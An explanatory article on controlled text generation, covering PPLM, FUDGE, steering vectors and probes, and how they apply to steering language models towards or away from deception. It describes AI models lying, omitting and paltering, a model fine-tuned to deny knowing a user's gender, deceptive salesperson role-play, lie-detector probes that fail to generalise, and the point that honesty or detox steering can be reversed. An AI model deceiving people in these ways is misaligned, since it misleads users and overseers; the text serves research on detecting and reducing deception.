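# Controlled text generation and steering language models toward or away from deception

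## What it means to steer generated text, and what counts as deception

Controlled text generation is an area of research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers try to give a model's output a chosen property, such as a cheerful tone, a set topic or the absence of insults, without making the text less readable. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats these as two separate demands. In its example, someone wants advice on growing tomatoes, and the reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow" meets only the first demand because it is on topic but ungrammatical.

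Researchers call the property they steer an attribute. Early work dealt mostly with sentiment, topic and toxicity. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to honesty, pushing a model away from statements that it represents as false or, for experiments, towards them. How well steering for honesty works depends partly on the mathematics of steering, which is the same for every attribute, and partly on what deception is, which makes honesty an unusual attribute.

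### From next-token probabilities to steering vectors

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text x is the product of all the steps:

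p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Researchers usually measure fluency with perplexity, which is also computed from these probabilities. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives every token of a passage a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were drawn from four equally likely options. Researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but it measures only how predictable the text is to the model, so a familiar false statement can score as well as a true one.

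The model processes its input through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which each layer adds two terms to the token's hidden state from the layer below. One term carries information from other tokens (attention), and the other comes from a small network that processes each token separately. A final step converts the last hidden state into next-token probabilities.

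A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes hidden states as input and estimates whether some property is present. It leaves the model's behaviour alone. A steering vector changes it. To build one for lying, a researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for a lie or for the truth, averages the hidden states at a chosen layer over each group, and subtracts:

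v = mean(h when lying) − mean(h when honest)

During generation, the researcher replaces each hidden state h at that layer with h + λv. A positive coefficient λ pushes the model towards lying, and a negative one pushes it away. Huan and colleagues refine the difference with principal component analysis, which finds the main axis of the differences between the pairs, but the plain difference of means is also common.

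The attribute classifier is any model that estimates p(a | x), the probability that text x has attribute a. It can read the text itself, or it can be a probe that reads hidden states. Researchers usually evaluate such classifiers by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a lie detector, this is the probability that a randomly drawn lie gets a higher lying score than a randomly drawn honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) prefer AUROC to accuracy in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. This is also a weakness for steering, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores, while steering uses their actual values.

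### The distribution that steering aims at

The methods intervene in different places, but to a first approximation they share a target:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)^w

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide by the total to make the probabilities sum to one. The number w is the control strength. At w = 0 the classifier has no effect, which leaves the base model. At w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) start from this version in *Plug and Play Language Models*, a method that adjusts hidden states by following a classifier's gradient. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) apply the formula token by token with an exponent above 1, to push harder than Bayes' rule would. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) uses the same exponent but writes it with a different letter. A model can also be trained toward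 this distribution. A fixed steering vector fits the formula more loosely, because adding it doesn't involve estimating p(a | x) for any particular text.

To see what w does, suppose a question has three possible answers, one truthful, one false and one nonsensical, with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An honesty classifier scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.99. The last score is a mistake one might expect from a classifier that never saw nonsense in training. At w = 1, multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.54, 0.03 and 0.099. Dividing these by their sum, 0.669, gives the second row of the table.

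| Strength w | Truthful | False | Nonsense | Average classifier score | KL divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.28 |

Weak control gives most of the benefit, since the false answer has almost disappeared at w = 1. Raising w further mainly favors nonsense over truth, because the classifier mistakenly scores nonsense at 0.99 and truth at 0.9. Each unit of w multiplies the odds of nonsense against truth by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. Those odds start at one to six, and nonsense becomes more likely than truth at a w of about 19. The average classifier score still rises with every increase in w in the table, so a researcher who watched only that number would report steady progress.

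The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the base distribution. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on training from human feedback, defines it as the average of log(steered probability / base probability) over texts drawn from the steered model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At w = 1, the three answers contribute 0.24, −0.09 and 0.06, for a total of 0.21. Many methods add a KL penalty, which grows with this distance, to keep the output near text that the base model would plausibly produce. Dathathri and colleagues warn that without a restraint like this, the text becomes improbable and ends up as a "fooling example", which the classifier rates highly but a reader would not.

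A KL penalty is a crude safeguard, however, because KL divergence measures how far the output distribution moves but not in which direction. In the toy example, moving all the probability onto the truthful answer would give a divergence of 0.51 nats, more than the 0.44 nats at w = 10, where the chance of nonsense is 30 per cent.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, distinguish two ways steering can go wrong. The target distribution may be a poor description of what one wants, or the method may sample badly from a good target. The toy example has the first problem, because even a perfect sampler at w = 30 would produce nonsense three times out of four. Fixing it requires a better classifier or a lower strength.

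### Errors, lies and misleading truths

An honesty classifier needs a definition of dishonesty, which philosophers have long debated. The traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that the person believe it. On this definition, a lie can be true by accident. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about the hiding place.

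Deception includes more than lying. Suppose clinical trials found that a supplement had no effect on anxiety, and a customer asks a chatbot about the supplement.

- In a factual error, the model has absorbed the wrong result and reports it: the trials were positive.
- In a hallucination, it has no information about the trials and produces a plausible sentence anyway, perhaps with an invented citation.
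- In a lie, it represents the trials as negative and calls them positive.
- In an omission, it describes the ingredients and the price and leaves out the trials, so that the customer goes on assuming that the product works.
- In a misleading truth, which philosophers call a palter, it replies that many buyers report feeling calmer. That may be so, and it invites a false conclusion.

The traditional definition of lying excludes omissions and palters, though some philosophers would widen it to include them. Both can still be deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) traces the idea that omissions can be deception to philosophers who hold that one can deceive by preventing a true belief or by letting a false one stand.

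*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not count it as deception when a model openly refuses to disclose something, protects private information, or omits irrelevant detail. It also excludes ordinary mistakes, undisguised harmful advice, and answers that a model considers and then corrects while reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires anything like intent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define it without intent, as any output that systematically produces or maintains false beliefs, so hallucination counts. They point out that a model could make the same false claim about a supplement, word for word, because it lacks knowledge, because its training rewarded agreement with the user, or because the user's false belief would serve a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*,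 are concerned only with the last case, strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

For steering, the useful definition lies between these two. Deception is a statement or omission that leads the listener to believe something the model represents as false. This definition excludes honest error and hallucination because steering a model towards honesty can at best bring out what the model already represents. It cannot supply, for example, a trial result that the model never learned.

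Most experiments on deception cover only part of what the term means. Shi and colleagues examined 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test false statements, 18 per cent test omission and only three touch on misleading truths. If a technique "reduces deception" on such benchmarks, that is mostly evidence that it reduces false statements.

Experiments also differ in what leads the model to deceive. In instructed deception, the prompt contains an explicit instruction to lie, as when Huan and colleagues give a model the line "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" In spontaneous deception, nobody asks for a falsehood but one would help the model reach its assigned goal, as when the same researchers have a model play a salesperson who must sell a product no matter what. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for deception even on benign prompts. Instructed lies are popular in research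 because the prompt itself provides the label, but Smith and colleagues argue that a model may treat the instruction as a request for fiction. When they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play a secret service agent who guards classified documents and must hide a security breach from the President, it described its own ramrod posture and unwavering expression between the lines of dialogue, which makes it unclear whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

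Some evidence suggests that spontaneous and instructed deception overlap inside a model. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, computed a difference-of-means direction for each in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Over the reply tokens, the cosine between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 means identical and chance is about 0.01. Probes trained on spontaneous deception ranked instructed cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous cases. The study covers only one model and uses machine-written scenarios, but it suggests that instructed deception, the more convenient source of training data, is also less informative.

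### Why honesty is harder to classify than sentiment

The text of a film review is enough to determine whether it is cheerful. Liang and colleagues remark that sentiment control does not require a model to prioritize factual accuracy, since the task concerns how a text conveys its content. Honesty depends on how the text relates to what the model believes.

In an experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*) trained a model to assume that its user is a woman and to deny knowing this. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, the model wrote in its private reasoning that the user was female, but replied, "I don't have any information about your gender". The same reply could be true if an ordinary chatbot gave it.

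Suppose a reply is honest in half of the situations in which a model gives it and a lie in the other half. The best score a classifier can give it from the words alone is 0.5. If the same is true of every candidate answer, the equal scores cancel when the target distribution is normalised, and steering changes nothing at any strength. A text classifier can still learn to recognise true statements, but then it steers towards accuracy rather than honesty. It would penalise an honest mistake and pass the prisoner's remark about the cemetery.

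One model can be more accurate than another but less honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that it answers consistently when asked again. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts this belief, whether or not the statement is true. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

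The words alone can reveal a good deal about whether a model is lying. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect instructed lies about simple true-or-false statements, without showing the probes the instruction to lie. With only the question and the reply, AUROC ranged from 0.78 on a Mistral model to 0.91 on Google's Gemma. With one layer of hidden states and 3,000 example transcripts, it reached 0.98. The text probe used compressed word counts, so a better text classifier might have scored higher. But every lie in the set was a false answer to a factual question, so the results may overstate how well text alone reveals misleading truths and omissions.

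Probes on hidden states also generalised poorly. When Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. It was close to chance on one kind, in which a model picks a wrong answer because the user seems dangerous. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which is present in the hidden states even when the prompt is excluded from the probe's input.

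It is hard to tell what a language model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie. Fine-tuning raises the same doubt, and Cooney and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. They found limited evidence of such contrary beliefs in seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively.

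Even carefully made labels are unreliable. Hopkins and colleagues collected candidate lies by comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure, then had GPT-5 review each case with access to the full facts. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. A classifier trained on such labels will learn some of their mistakes, and a high control strength will magnify them, just as it magnified the score of 0.99 for nonsense.

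## Steering hidden states with a classifier's gradient: the Plug and Play Language Model

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) steers a language model with a small classifier, without changing the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers at Uber AI, Caltech and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published it in December 2019. They tested it on a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. GPT-2 only continues the text it receives and had no training in following instructions, so a user could not simply ask it for a cheerful paragraph.

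The usual way to control a language model's output was to fine-tune the whole model for each attribute or train a new one that accepts labels. Salesforce did the latter with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that reads one of about 50 control codes at the start of a text. PPLM's classifiers could be 100,000 times smaller than the model they steered, and users could swap one for another.

Today's chat models are far larger than GPT-2 and follow instructions, so the figures below are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. PPLM's components have outlasted the method, and researchers who steer models towards honesty still use probes, penalties for leaving the base distribution, and selection among several samples.

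### How PPLM produces one token

In GPT-2, attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. For a later token, the layer compares another vector with all the keys to determine how much weight each earlier token gets, then takes the weighted average of the values. The keys and values are all the model needs from the earlier text to predict what comes next, so the software caches them. Editing the cache therefore changes the information that later tokens receive from the earlier text without changing the text itself or the model's parameters.

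Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the attribute is science. PPLM produces the next token in five steps.

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities (the forward pass), and the attribute classifier turns the result into an estimate of log p(a | x).
2. The software works backwards through the network from that estimate to the cache. This gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the cache raises the estimate fastest.
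3. It takes a short step in that direction and adds it to a correction, which starts at zero. It goes through steps 1 to 3 between three and ten times.
4. The model computes new next-token probabilities from the corrected cache.
5. The software draws a token from the ten most probable, appends it and starts again.

The update in step 3 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here H is the cache and ΔH the correction. The step size α acts as the control strength, and at α = 0 the output is the base model's. The software computes the gradient's length ‖g‖ separately for each layer, and the exponent γ sets how much of that length the software divides out. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues set γ to 1, so every step moves each layer's cache by exactly α. As a side effect, the steps do not shrink once the text has the attribute. When the classifier already rates the text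 as positive, the gradient is close to zero, but dividing by its length restores the step to full size. For topics, they set γ to 1.5 and used the largest gradient so far in the passage as the length, which keeps the steps small at points where a topic word is unlikely.

They tried two kinds of attribute classifier. The simpler one is a list of words, such as "atom", "laws" and "experiment" for science. It needs no training, and its estimate is the log of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token:

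log p(a | x) = log Σ p(next token = wᵢ)

Raising this number also makes related words more likely. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first word from the list. Dathathri and colleagues see this as the advantage of editing the cache, because boosting the listed words directly doesn't make related words more likely.

Sentiment is harder to capture in a list, so PPLM uses a probe trained on film reviews with five grades of sentiment. The probe averages the last layer's hidden states over the text and applies a single linear layer, with 1,025 parameters per grade. It has to classify text that includes the next token, but the model has not sampled that token yet, and one cannot compute a gradient through a random draw. PPLM therefore feeds the model a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, each weighted by its current probability. The resulting gradient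 is slightly biased but quick to compute.

If a probe estimates p(a | h) as σ(θ · h), where σ is the logistic function and θ the probe's weights, the gradient of log p(a | h) with respect to h is (1 − p)θ, which points along θ for any text. If PPLM applied such a probe to the same hidden states that it edits, normalised gradient steps would therefore amount to adding a fixed vector, as with the steering vectors of the previous section. The direction of PPLM's edits instead varies from token to token because the probe reads the last layer while the edits go into the caches of all layers, and the gradient has to pass through the network in between.

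PPLM is designed to sample from the target distribution p(x) · p(a | x), but it isn't guaranteed to do so. Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019), in *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, present it as an approximation to a Langevin sampler, an algorithm that follows gradients, adds random noise at each step and rejects some of its moves. Given enough time, such a sampler produces texts in the proportions given by the target distribution. PPLM's update omits the noise and the rejections, and it stops after at most ten steps.

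### The safeguards

If PPLM optimises for positive text and nothing else, Madotto and colleagues report, the output can become "great great great great great". PPLM has seven separate safeguards against this, if one counts the small step size. The settings differ by task:

| Setting | Topic | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
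| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fusion weight | 0.9 (religion 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Part of the cache that PPLM edits | last 5 tokens | all | all |
| Samples per batch, and how many it keeps | 10, keeps 3 | 10, keeps 1 | 1, no reranking |
| Minimum diversity score | 0.85 | 0.9 | none |

PPLM includes the KL penalty in the update itself, which raises log p(a | x) minus 0.01 times the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions. This penalty is weak. Doubling the classifier's probability adds 0.69 nats to the objective, so the divergence would have to grow by 69 nats to cancel the gain. In the toy example of the previous section, a shift to 74 per cent nonsense produced a divergence of only 1.28 nats. The distribution that maximises the average of log p(a | x) minus 0.01 times the divergence is the target formula with a control strength w of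 1/0.01, or 100. PPLM's objective does not match this exactly, but the comparison suggests that the penalty alone would permit very heavy steering, and that most of the restraint comes from taking only a few short steps.

Geometric fusion comes after the updates. PPLM draws the next token from a mixture of the steered distribution p̃ and the base distribution p, with a fusion weight g:

p_final ∝ p̃^g · p^(1 − g) = p · (p̃ / p)^g

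At g = 1 this is the steered distribution, and at g = 0 it is the base model's. Suppose steering has raised the probability of "experiment" from 0.001 to 0.5 and left the proportions among all other words unchanged. A fusion weight of 0.95 lowers it to 0.41, a weight of 0.9 to 0.33 and a weight of 0.8 to 0.20. As the second form of the equation shows, fusion shrinks all of steering's changes by the same factor on a log scale, so it weakens the wanted changes along with the harmful ones, much as a lower control strength would.

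When steering toward a topic, PPLM edits only the keys and values of the last five tokens, which saves computation and, according to Dathathri and colleagues, makes the passages more fluent. It can also stop editing after the first 20 tokens and let the model continue on its own. In their example, a passage about potatoes generated with a step size of 0.03, updating at every token makes the text repeat the word "experiment" over and over. With the same settings and an early stop, the text continues in sentences, though it makes little sense, and describes an experiment that measures how easily food turns into a drug.

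The remaining safeguards act on finished passages. PPLM computes the share of distinct words, distinct word pairs and distinct triples in each sample, and discards the sample if the average of the three is too low. A passage of 50 words with 36 different words, 47 different pairs and no repeated triple scores about 0.89 and would pass the topic threshold of 0.85. One word repeated 50 times scores 0.02. PPLM then reranks the remaining samples and keeps those that the attribute classifier rates highest.

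### What each part contributed

Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants to separate the effect of the cache updates from that of reranking. The variants used neither method, only cache updates, only reranking, or both. For topics, each variant generated 420 passages across seven topics and 20 openings, such as "The issue focused on". For sentiment, each generated 45 positive and 45 negative passages from 15 openings, such as "The chicken". Nine paid annotators compared pairs of passages from different variants, with three annotators judging each pair. They chose which passage fitted the attribute better, or answered "both" or "neither", and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

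| Variant | On topic | Right sentiment | Fluency (topic) | Fluency (sentiment) | Perplexity (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.60 | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.68 | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Cache updates only | 46.9% | 39.6% | 3.39 | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Both | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.52 | 3.29 | 46.6 |

(The paper's running text swaps the first two topic figures. Its breakdown by topic agrees with the table.)

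For topics, nearly all the improvement in control came from the cache updates, which made the text slightly less fluent. For sentiment, reranking, which chooses the best of ten ordinary GPT-2 samples, succeeded slightly more often than updating the cache, and annotators rated its text much more fluent, at 3.65 against 2.79. Reranking probably also took less computation. PPLM ran ten forward and backward passes for every token of a sentiment passage, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so the same computation could have produced about 30 ordinary samples.

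Combining cache updates with reranking did better than either alone. Reranking added 34 points when used with the cache updates but only 22 when used with the base model. It also recovered about two thirds of the lost fluency, presumably because it removed the most repetitive passages.

Sentiment passages generated with the cache updates had slightly lower perplexity than the base model's, even though their human fluency score was three quarters of a point lower. This may be partly because repetitive text is easy to predict. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) tests samplers that involve no trained model, and one that produces periodic text reached a perplexity between 4.7 and 7.1, compared with 17.1 for human web text. If a passage is awkward in one place and repetitive in another, the effects on its average perplexity can cancel out.

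The percentages are only approximate, because a passage could lose credit when shown beside a better one. The full method scored 73.7 per cent on sentiment when shown beside its own weaker variants, but 61.1 per cent beside weighted decoding, a baseline that multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's score. The gaps were smaller when an automatic sentiment classifier trained on other film reviews did the scoring. Its scores ranged from 52.2 per cent for the base model to 78.8 for the full method, with the cache updates (64.4) slightly ahead of reranking (62.2). The base model's score is close to chance, as expected if the classifier had to label every passage positive or negative while the annotators could answer "neither".

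The full method performed well against other systems. In the comparison with CTRL, it was on topic in 56.0 per cent of cases and CTRL in 50.0, although CTRL has more than four times as many parameters. CTRL did better on sentiment, with 76.7 per cent to PPLM's 70.0. An early version of weighted decoding reached only 18.9 per cent on sentiment, but later methods that reweight tokens are both faster and more effective than PPLM.

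The method worked less well for a third attribute, clickbait. The cache updates alone, guided by a clickbait probe, scored 33.3 per cent, below the base model's 36.3, and lowered fluency from 3.46 to 2.85. Reranking alone scored 48.9 per cent, and the two combined scored 60.7. With 45 passages per variant, the small drop in score may be chance, but there is no sign that the updates helped on their own.

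The comparison cannot show what the KL penalty and geometric fusion each contribute, because every variant with cache updates had both. Dathathri and colleagues did not remove one while keeping the other, and the repeated "great" illustrates what happens without any pull towards the base model. Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021) came closest to a separate test in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, where they used PPLM on replies for a booking assistant. They varied the fusion weight, the step size and the KL weight, and printed example outputs without scoring them. The KL weight mattered least. With a fusion weight of 0.5, the replies were broken at KL weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, while at a fusion weight of 0.1 they stayed well formed even when the step size rose a hundredfold. This fits the estimate that a KL weight of 0.01 restrains very little, but a dozen examples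 from one narrow task are too few to confirm it.

### Why reranking helped sentiment more than topic

Reranking can only choose among passages the model already generates. Dathathri and colleagues use this to explain why reranking added 22 points for sentiment but fewer than five for topics: GPT-2 often writes something negative without steering, but rarely writes about a given topic, such as the military. Madotto and colleagues make the same argument against the simplest method, which is to keep sampling until a passage fits. They write that this could take exponentially long for a rare topic.

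If the attribute has a base rate of b among the samples and the classifier never errs, the best of ten independent samples has the attribute with probability 1 − (1 − b)^10. This formula fits the sentiment experiment, where PPLM kept one of ten samples. In the topic experiment it kept three of ten, so the calculation instead gives the average fraction of those three that would have the attribute.

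| Attribute | Base model | Reranking with a perfect classifier | Reranking as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 3.7% | 31% | 28.1% |
| Negative sentiment | 34.8% | 99% | 54.8% |
| Topic (average of seven) | 11.1% | 36% | 15.8% |

The calculation supports only part of the explanation. A low base rate does limit what reranking can achieve, and keeping three samples limits it further. But positive text was rarer than on-topic text, and reranking still increased its frequency more than sevenfold, close to the maximum possible. For topics, reranking achieved much less than the base rate allowed.

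The word lists are a likely reason, because a passage can make the listed words probable without being about the topic, particularly when the lists include common words such as "state" and "order" for politics or "leave" and "front" for the military. For the topic of space, reranking lowered relevance from 7.2 to 5.0 per cent. The columns are only roughly comparable because of how the annotators judged the passages, and each sentiment was tested on 45 passages per variant. Still, the gain from reranking seems to depend on how often the base model produces a suitable text and how well the classifier recognises one.

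This also explains why combining the cache updates with reranking worked well. The updates raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 19.3 to 39.6 per cent, which gave the reranker more suitable passages to choose from. The same applies to honesty. If a model lies in one reply out of five, ten samples will almost certainly include an honest one. If it lies in 99 out of 100, the chance that ten samples include an honest reply is only about one in ten, and without one even a perfect lie detector has nothing honest to select.

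### What happens when the steps are too large

Dathathri and colleagues show the effect of the step size on passages that open with "The potato", with science as the topic and everything else fixed. At 0.001, the passage reads like an encyclopedia entry. At 0.01, the setting used in the main experiments, it reads like science reporting, and at 0.04 it describes the potato as having a structure called "electron spin resonance". At 0.05, the passage opens with a remark about a delicious treat and a laboratory, but the next sentence is little more than the word "experiment" repeated. At 0.1, the repetition starts after "The potato, which scientists at the lab" and continues to the end.

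The passage at 0.01 illustrates a different risk, that text can meet both of PPLM's requirements and still be false. It reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found potatoes to be more toxic when grown on genetically engineered wheat and corn. The sentence is fluent and sounds scientific, but it is nonsense attributed to a real university. Unsteered GPT-2 also invents facts, and neither the word list nor the pull towards the base model would make that less likely.

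The repetition starts because the objective rewards a high probability for words from the list at every token, while a passage about science needs such words only now and then. Dathathri and colleagues normalised by the largest gradient to reduce this mismatch, but the normalisation is too weak at large steps. Once the repetition has begun, the KL penalty and the fusion probably do little to stop it, since both measure distance from the base model and models of this kind assign high probability to repeated text, as *Hacking Generative Perplexity* shows. After "experiment experiment experiment", another "experiment" is no longer unlikely. This would explain why the remedies that worked, stopping the updates early and discarding repetitive samples, do not rely on the base model's probabilities.

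Milder forms of the problem appear at smaller step sizes. Dathathri and colleagues raised the step size to 0.02 or 0.03 to steer openings towards unrelated topics, such as a potato towards religion. They describe the results as fluent and sensible, and many are. But the passage that combines pizza with space satisfies the word list with the wrong sense of "space", describing a restaurant with "seating space with space to accommodate two additional space spaces".

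Later users found no step size that works everywhere:

- For the models in their public code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn that the best settings differ from those in the paper by a factor of about five. Against repetitive text they recommend a smaller step, a larger KL weight, a smaller fusion weight or edits to fewer tokens.
- In a comparison on dialogue, *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020) reports the best accuracy at a step size of 0.07, which is above the value that ruined the potato passage. Larger steps again traded fluency for control, and reranking again raised accuracy considerably.
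- On the booking assistant, Tsai and colleagues obtained a loop of placeholders at a step size of 0.01 and a fusion weight of 0.9, which are the original topic settings, even though their KL weight was a hundred times larger.

Steering the booking assistant also caused content errors that are harder to see in open-ended text. Its replies had to convey given facts, such as a restaurant's name and city, and Tsai and colleagues counted how often a reply dropped, repeated or invented one. When PPLM steered towards positive sentiment, this error rate rose from 0.010 to 0.026, although only 32.5 per cent of the replies were positive. Stronger steering raised that share but made the errors significantly worse. Steering for honesty has the same constraint, since an honest answer has to keep its content intact.

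### Steering away from toxic text

PPLM can also steer text away from an attribute such as toxicity, by using a classifier's gradient to lower the toxicity score. Dathathri and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on labelled online comments and tested it on adversarial triggers, which are strings of odd words that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Four volunteers labelled 50 passages for each of ten triggers, with and without steering. Steering reduced the share of toxic passages from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent, with a steep drop for every trigger. PPLM drew only one sample per passage, so none of the reduction came from reranking.

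Results with ordinary prompts were more mixed. Toxic passages fell from 5 to 3 out of 50 with the prompt "Asians" and from 6 to 2 with "Jews", but rose from 4 to 5 with "Blacks". None of these changes is statistically significant. Samples of 50 are too small to detect a modest reduction from a rate of about 10 per cent, so the method may have helped a little or not at all.

The large effect on the triggers has two possible explanations. The classifier's gradient may have steered the model away from toxic text, as intended. Or the triggers, which had been tuned to exploit the unmodified GPT-2, may have been so brittle that any change to the cache would have stopped them from working. A control with edits of the same size in a random direction would have distinguished the two, but the study did not include one. It also did not rate the fluency of the detoxified passages, which matters because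 incoherent text is rarely toxic.

Reversing the sign of the step turns the detoxifier into a generator of toxic text, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. Every method that steers towards honesty with a classifier's gradient or a fixed vector can likewise be reversed to steer towards deception.

### The cost of a gradient at every token

PPLM's main practical drawback is that it is slow. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied it to DialoGPT, a relative of GPT-2 that Microsoft trained on Reddit conversations. It needed 148.5 seconds per token on one graphics card, so a 20-token reply would have taken about 50 minutes. They also varied the number of updates and the step size, and found that replies lost their fluency when both passed a threshold. The range of settings that gave fluent replies with the intended sentiment was narrower for negative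 replies than for positive ones. They suspect that Microsoft had filtered toxic conversations out of DialoGPT's training data, which biased it toward positive replies.

Their results also hint that steering partly exploits the classifier that guides it. After steering, that classifier accepted 73 per cent of the replies, while independent classifiers, which they had trained on other data, accepted 50 per cent. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the datasets, but it could also arise if steering partly changed features that only the first classifier responds to.

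To avoid the delay, Madotto and colleagues used PPLM to write a set of steered replies and then trained adapters on them. Adapters are small modules that sit between the layers of the frozen model and add less than 1.5 per cent to its parameters. With an adapter, generating a token took 0.123 seconds. The independent classifiers accepted 70 per cent of the replies, and perplexity fell from 45.9 to 41.6. The adapters thus did better than PPLM, though their replies were more repetitive (for example, "so so bad").

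Work on honesty has mostly dropped the gradient. In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to separate true from false answers, then added the probes' directions to the model's attention outputs as a constant, which takes almost no extra time per token. They call this a low-order approximation of PPLM. This constant is the same whatever the model is writing, whereas a gradient can adapt to the text, especially with the nonlinear classifiers used in later gradient methods.

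## Reweighting the next word: FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts and the point where fluency collapses

PPLM is slow because it edits hidden states and needs a gradient for every edit. A cheaper approach leaves the inside of the network alone and changes only its output, the list of next-token probabilities. FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts, three methods from 2020 and 2021, all work this way. FUDGE and GeDi apply the target formula one token at a time:

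p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(a | text so far + next token)^w

The base model supplies the first factor. The second takes a lot of computation, because the classifier has to score a different text for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary.

### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, reduce computation by using a small classifier and scoring only the 200 most probable tokens. They leave w at 1. Their main idea is to have the classifier estimate, from the beginning of a text, how likely the finished text is to have the attribute. They train it on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the whole text.

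Bayes' rule requires exactly this quantity. At w = 1, each step multiplies the base probability by

p(a | text so far + next token) / p(a | text so far)

Over a whole text, the numerator of each step cancels the denominator of the next, so the product is proportional to p(x) · p(a | x), the target distribution for finished texts. The cancellation fails if the classifier scores only the fragment written so far. It also fails when w is above 1, because the sum that normalises each step no longer matches the previous numerator. Strong token-by-token steering therefore misses the whole-text target even with a perfect classifier.

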